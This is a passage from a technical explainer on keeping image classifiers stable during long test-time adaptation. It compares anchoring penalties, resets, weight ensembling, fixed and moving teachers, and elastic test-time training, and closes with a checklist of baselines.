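On the longest stream, the uniform penalty cuts the error by 35 points, and weighting the penalty cuts it by another two points. On the short ImageNet-C stream, the uniform penalty makes almost no difference. These weights aren't Fisher information, so the test doesn't show what Fisher weighting would add, but the results suggest a large gain is unlikely.

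As a side effect, the weighting weakens the penalty on a layer as that layer turns away from its original direction, because ψ falls. A layer that has turned by 60 degrees gets a quarter of the full penalty strength. In the experiment with right and wrong predictions, learning from wrong ones changed the last two blocks of the network most, so the penalty weakens where the damage is greatest. Chuah and colleagues also freeze the final block, which avoids part of the problem.

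Adding the frozen block and EATA's filter reduced the error on the longest stream to 51.0%, compared with 52.0% for EATA. On CCC-Medium, the full method reached 42.7% accuracy, about four points above RDumb and seven above EATA.

### Resetting on a schedule or on a warning

Periodic resetting works because ETA adapts quickly. In *RDumb*'s tests, ETA's accuracy on a new corruption peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 updates, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. Resetting every 1,000 steps therefore removes the accumulated errors and requires only a short recovery. In tuning, accuracy was similar with resets every 500 steps (46.0%), 1,000 steps (46.7%) and 2,000 steps (46.4%), but it fell to 42.1% at 125 steps because the model spent too much time recovering.

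A reset doesn't guarantee a gain. With a Swin transformer on CCC-Hard, RDumb scored 8.0% and the unadapted model scored 9.3%. A reset also discards useful adaptation along with the errors.

Lim and colleagues reset only when the model seems close to collapse. A collapsing model assigns most images to a few classes, so they average the class scores over each batch, apply the softmax and compute the negative entropy of the result. A high value means the predictions are concentrated in a few classes. When the value rises above its own running average, they reset the layers nearest the output, and they reset more layers the further it rises. Because the threshold follows past values, a stream with naturally unbalanced classes needn't trigger constant resets.

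A Fisher-weighted penalty then helps recover what the resets erased. It pulls the model toward an average of earlier adapted weights rather than toward the original weights. Its strength is proportional to φ², where φ is the share of the batch on which the current and original models predict different classes.

The table shows percentage accuracy on CCC-Hard for three base methods. ROID is an adaptation method that already pulls the weights towards their original values.

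| Base method | No reset | Every 1,000 steps | On a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | 0.3 | 9.8 | 17.1 |
| EATA | 0.8 | 11.1 | 16.2 |
| ROID | 12.5 | 15.4 | 22.2 |

Most of the benefit comes from choosing when and how much to reset. In an ablation with ROID, removing the Fisher-weighted penalty lowered accuracy on CCC-Hard from 21.4% to 20.2%, while resetting all layers each time lowered it to 16.0%.

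### Mixing in the original weights

ROID comes from Marsden, Döbler and Yang, in *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction*. After each update, it replaces the weights with a mixture of the adapted and original ones:

θ ← αθ + (1 − α)θ₀

This weight ensembling multiplies every weight's distance from its original value by α. If α were 0.999, each step would remove 0.1% of the distance. CoTTA's random restoration has the same effect on average at the 0.1% rate that *RDumb* used. Weight ensembling works like a uniform penalty with a fixed anchor, and it needs no importances, labels or old data. It can't overshoot the original values, because α lies between 0 and 1.

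Marsden and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 with Tent to one corruption at a time, then tested it on the others and on clean images. They compared a moderate learning rate with one ten times higher. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, the higher rate reduced the error on the corruption being learned by 1.7 points but raised the error on clean images by 3.9. With weight ensembling, the higher rate still reduced the error on the learned corruption by 1.8 points, but it raised the error on clean images by only 0.9, about three-quarters less than before.

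### A teacher that moves or stays still

In CoTTA and similar methods, the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. After n updates, the original weights make up a fraction βⁿ of that average, where β is now the averaging factor. With the usual β of 0.999, the fraction is 37% after 1,000 updates and less than 0.005% after 10,000. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, and it passes their errors on to the current student.

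Sójka and colleagues froze the teacher's weights instead. They first tested this using only CoTTA's consistency loss, without its random restoration. On one pass through ImageNet-C, the student reached 27.3% accuracy with a moving teacher and 28.8% with a fixed one. Averaged over 20 passes, accuracy was 7.9% with the moving teacher and 31.3% with the fixed one. On CCC-Medium, the averages were 1.6% and 27.2%, respectively. The student can still do more than copy the frozen model, because the teacher receives altered versions of the images and uses statistics from the current batch.

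A fixed teacher can also limit a model's accuracy. With the complete CoTTA method, accuracy over 20 passes was 52.8% with the moving teacher and 35.4% with the fixed one, but on CCC it was 8.3% with the moving teacher and 26.3% with the fixed one. In another CoTTA test, an intermediate setting, β = 0.9999, did better than a fixed teacher over 20 passes but worse by the end of 100. Tuning β on a shorter stream is risky unless the developer knows how long the actual stream will last.

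### Elastic test-time training

In *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea behind EWC within a single long input. Their model takes images of a scene, each with a known camera position and time, and renders the scene from a new position at a chosen time.

Most of the model's weights, called slow weights, stay fixed after training. Each block also contains a small network whose fast weights change as the model processes its input, storing a memory of the scene. The model turns each image patch into a key, a value and a query, each a list of numbers. It updates the fast weights so that the small network's output for each key more closely matches the corresponding value, then applies the network to the queries. The target values are computed from the input, so the updates require no labels.

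An earlier method, large-chunk test-time training, updates the fast weights once per chunk of thousands of patches. Nothing limits how far they move, and in practice it works best with the whole input as one chunk, which takes a lot of memory. Ma and colleagues add a pull after each update:

θ_{c+1} = θ′_c − λF_c(θ′_c − θ∗_c)

Here θ′_c is a fast weight just after the update on chunk c, θ∗_c is its anchor and F_c its importance. The importance is a running average of squared updates:

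F_{c+1} = αF_c + (1 − α)(θ′_c − θ_c)²

The best-performing anchor is also a running average, θ∗ ← βθ∗ + (1 − β)θ. Ma and colleagues set α, β and λ to 0.5 after a search. Suppose a weight and its anchor are both at 1.0, its importance is 0.5, and the update moves the weight to 1.4. The penalty pulls the weight back by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1, to 1.3. Its importance becomes 0.33 and its anchor moves to 1.15.

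F is only loosely a Fisher diagonal. With plain gradient steps, a squared update would be proportional to the squared gradient of the whole chunk's loss, but the method also normalises the fast weights, which changes that relation.

The ablations used clips of moving scenes from the Stereo4D dataset, with 32 input images in four chunks of 2,048 patches. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how closely the drawn image matches the real one, and a rise of three decibels halves the squared error. The ablation runs that used an anchor measured importance by the absolute size of the updates, in the style of Memory Aware Synapses.

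| Anchor | Training loss (×1,000) | Test PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| No pull | 2.04 | 26.9 |
| Fast weights at the start of each chunk | 1.71 | 27.0 |
| Fixed at the initial fast weights | 3.00 | 28.3 |
| Running average | 2.28 | 29.9 |

The running average gives the best test result even though its training loss is higher than without the pull, so it seems to reduce overfitting. Some smaller differences may be chance, because runs with and without the pull differed by 0.9 decibels even when the whole input was one chunk, where the pull should have almost no effect according to the paper's analysis.

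The importance formula mattered much less than the anchor. Computing importance from squared updates gave 29.8, using their absolute size gave 29.9, and a version modelled on Synaptic Intelligence gave 30.0. The ablations don't include a penalty that weights all parameters equally, so they don't show whether weighting them separately helps at all.

Ma and colleagues then trained larger models, using Synaptic Intelligence to measure importance. The table compares their best results, at 256 by 256 pixels, with those of the strongest rival in each test.

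| Test | Elastic model, PSNR | Best rival, PSNR | Rival's resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereo4D, moving scenes | 32.2 | 27.2 (MoVieS) | 504 × 504 |
| NVIDIA, moving scenes | 23.9 | 21.5 (MoSca) | 379 × 672 |
| DL3DV, static scenes | 26.7 | 26.9 (tttLVSM) | 540 × 960 |

The comparison is rough because the resolutions differ. MoSca takes about 45 minutes to optimise each scene, whereas the elastic model needs a single pass. On static scenes, tttLVSM does about as well using large-chunk training without the elastic pull. The elastic model's result there comes from a version for static scenes, and the version for moving scenes scored 24.6. There was no full-size model without the pull, so the evidence for elasticity comes from the ablations.

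The pull preserves what the fast weights have stored about the current scene, rather than an old task. If it failed, the model would forget the start of a video but keep its general skill, which is in the slow weights and doesn't change during use. The model also has to learn with the pull in place. One trained on single chunks and tested on four scored only 22.0.

The ablations do not yet test long streams, since their clips had at most 136 frames. Ma and colleagues leave training on much longer sequences to future work. With β at 0.5, the initial fast weights make up a sixteenth of the anchor after four chunks and about a millionth after 20.

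### Fixed anchor, moving anchor or reset

A simple calculation shows how the three strategies differ. Suppose each of the 117,000 updates in a CCC run pushes a weight one unit in the same direction. At each step, a pull removes 1% of the weight's distance from its anchor, and the moving anchor moves 0.1% of the way toward the weight.

| Strategy | What it preserves | How it fails | Furthest drift in the example |
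|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed anchor | The original model's behaviour | It can't fully follow a lasting change | 100 units |
| Moving anchor | What the model has learned recently | It follows slow errors and loses the original | 10,700 units, still growing |
| Reset every 1,000 steps | The original weights exactly, at each reset | It discards useful learning and must recover | 1,000 units |

The same limits apply to useful changes. If a lasting change in conditions required the weight to move 500 units, the weight would never get that far with the fixed anchor. It would take about 4,600 updates with the moving anchor, and 500 updates after every reset in the model with resets.

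A fixed anchor therefore suits a model whose original conditions are likely to return. A moving anchor is safer when something other than the model's own predictions can correct its errors, or when the memory only has to last for one input, as in elastic test-time training. Resetting is the best default when a brief loss of accuracy is acceptable.

### Checks for a long run

- **The unadapted model.** Run it on the same stream, along with a version that only recomputes μ and σ. An adapted model can beat the first and still be worse than the second, as EATA was on repeated CIFAR-10-C.
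- **Periodic reset.** Use the same adaptation loss and restore the original weights every 1,000 steps or so. A more complicated method should beat this over the whole stream.
- **A uniform penalty.** Give every weight the same importance and search for the strength again, on a stream about as long as the one expected in use. Any remaining advantage is what the Fisher weighting adds.
- **No penalty.** Keep the filter, learning rate and everything else the same. If this version survives too, the stream is too short or too easy to test the protection.
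- **Accuracy on held-back in-distribution data over time.** At regular intervals, freeze a copy of the model and test it on labelled data like the original training set. Ye, Hu and Yang (2026), in *Multi-Task Test-time Adaptation via Gradient Consensus and Plasticity Constraint*, found that performance on such data fell below the unadapted model's on all three tasks of a plant dataset. It also helps to count the images that the original model classified correctly and the adapted one gets wrong. For CoTTA, Sójka and colleagues found that this share kept rising even on streams where its overall accuracy was still high.
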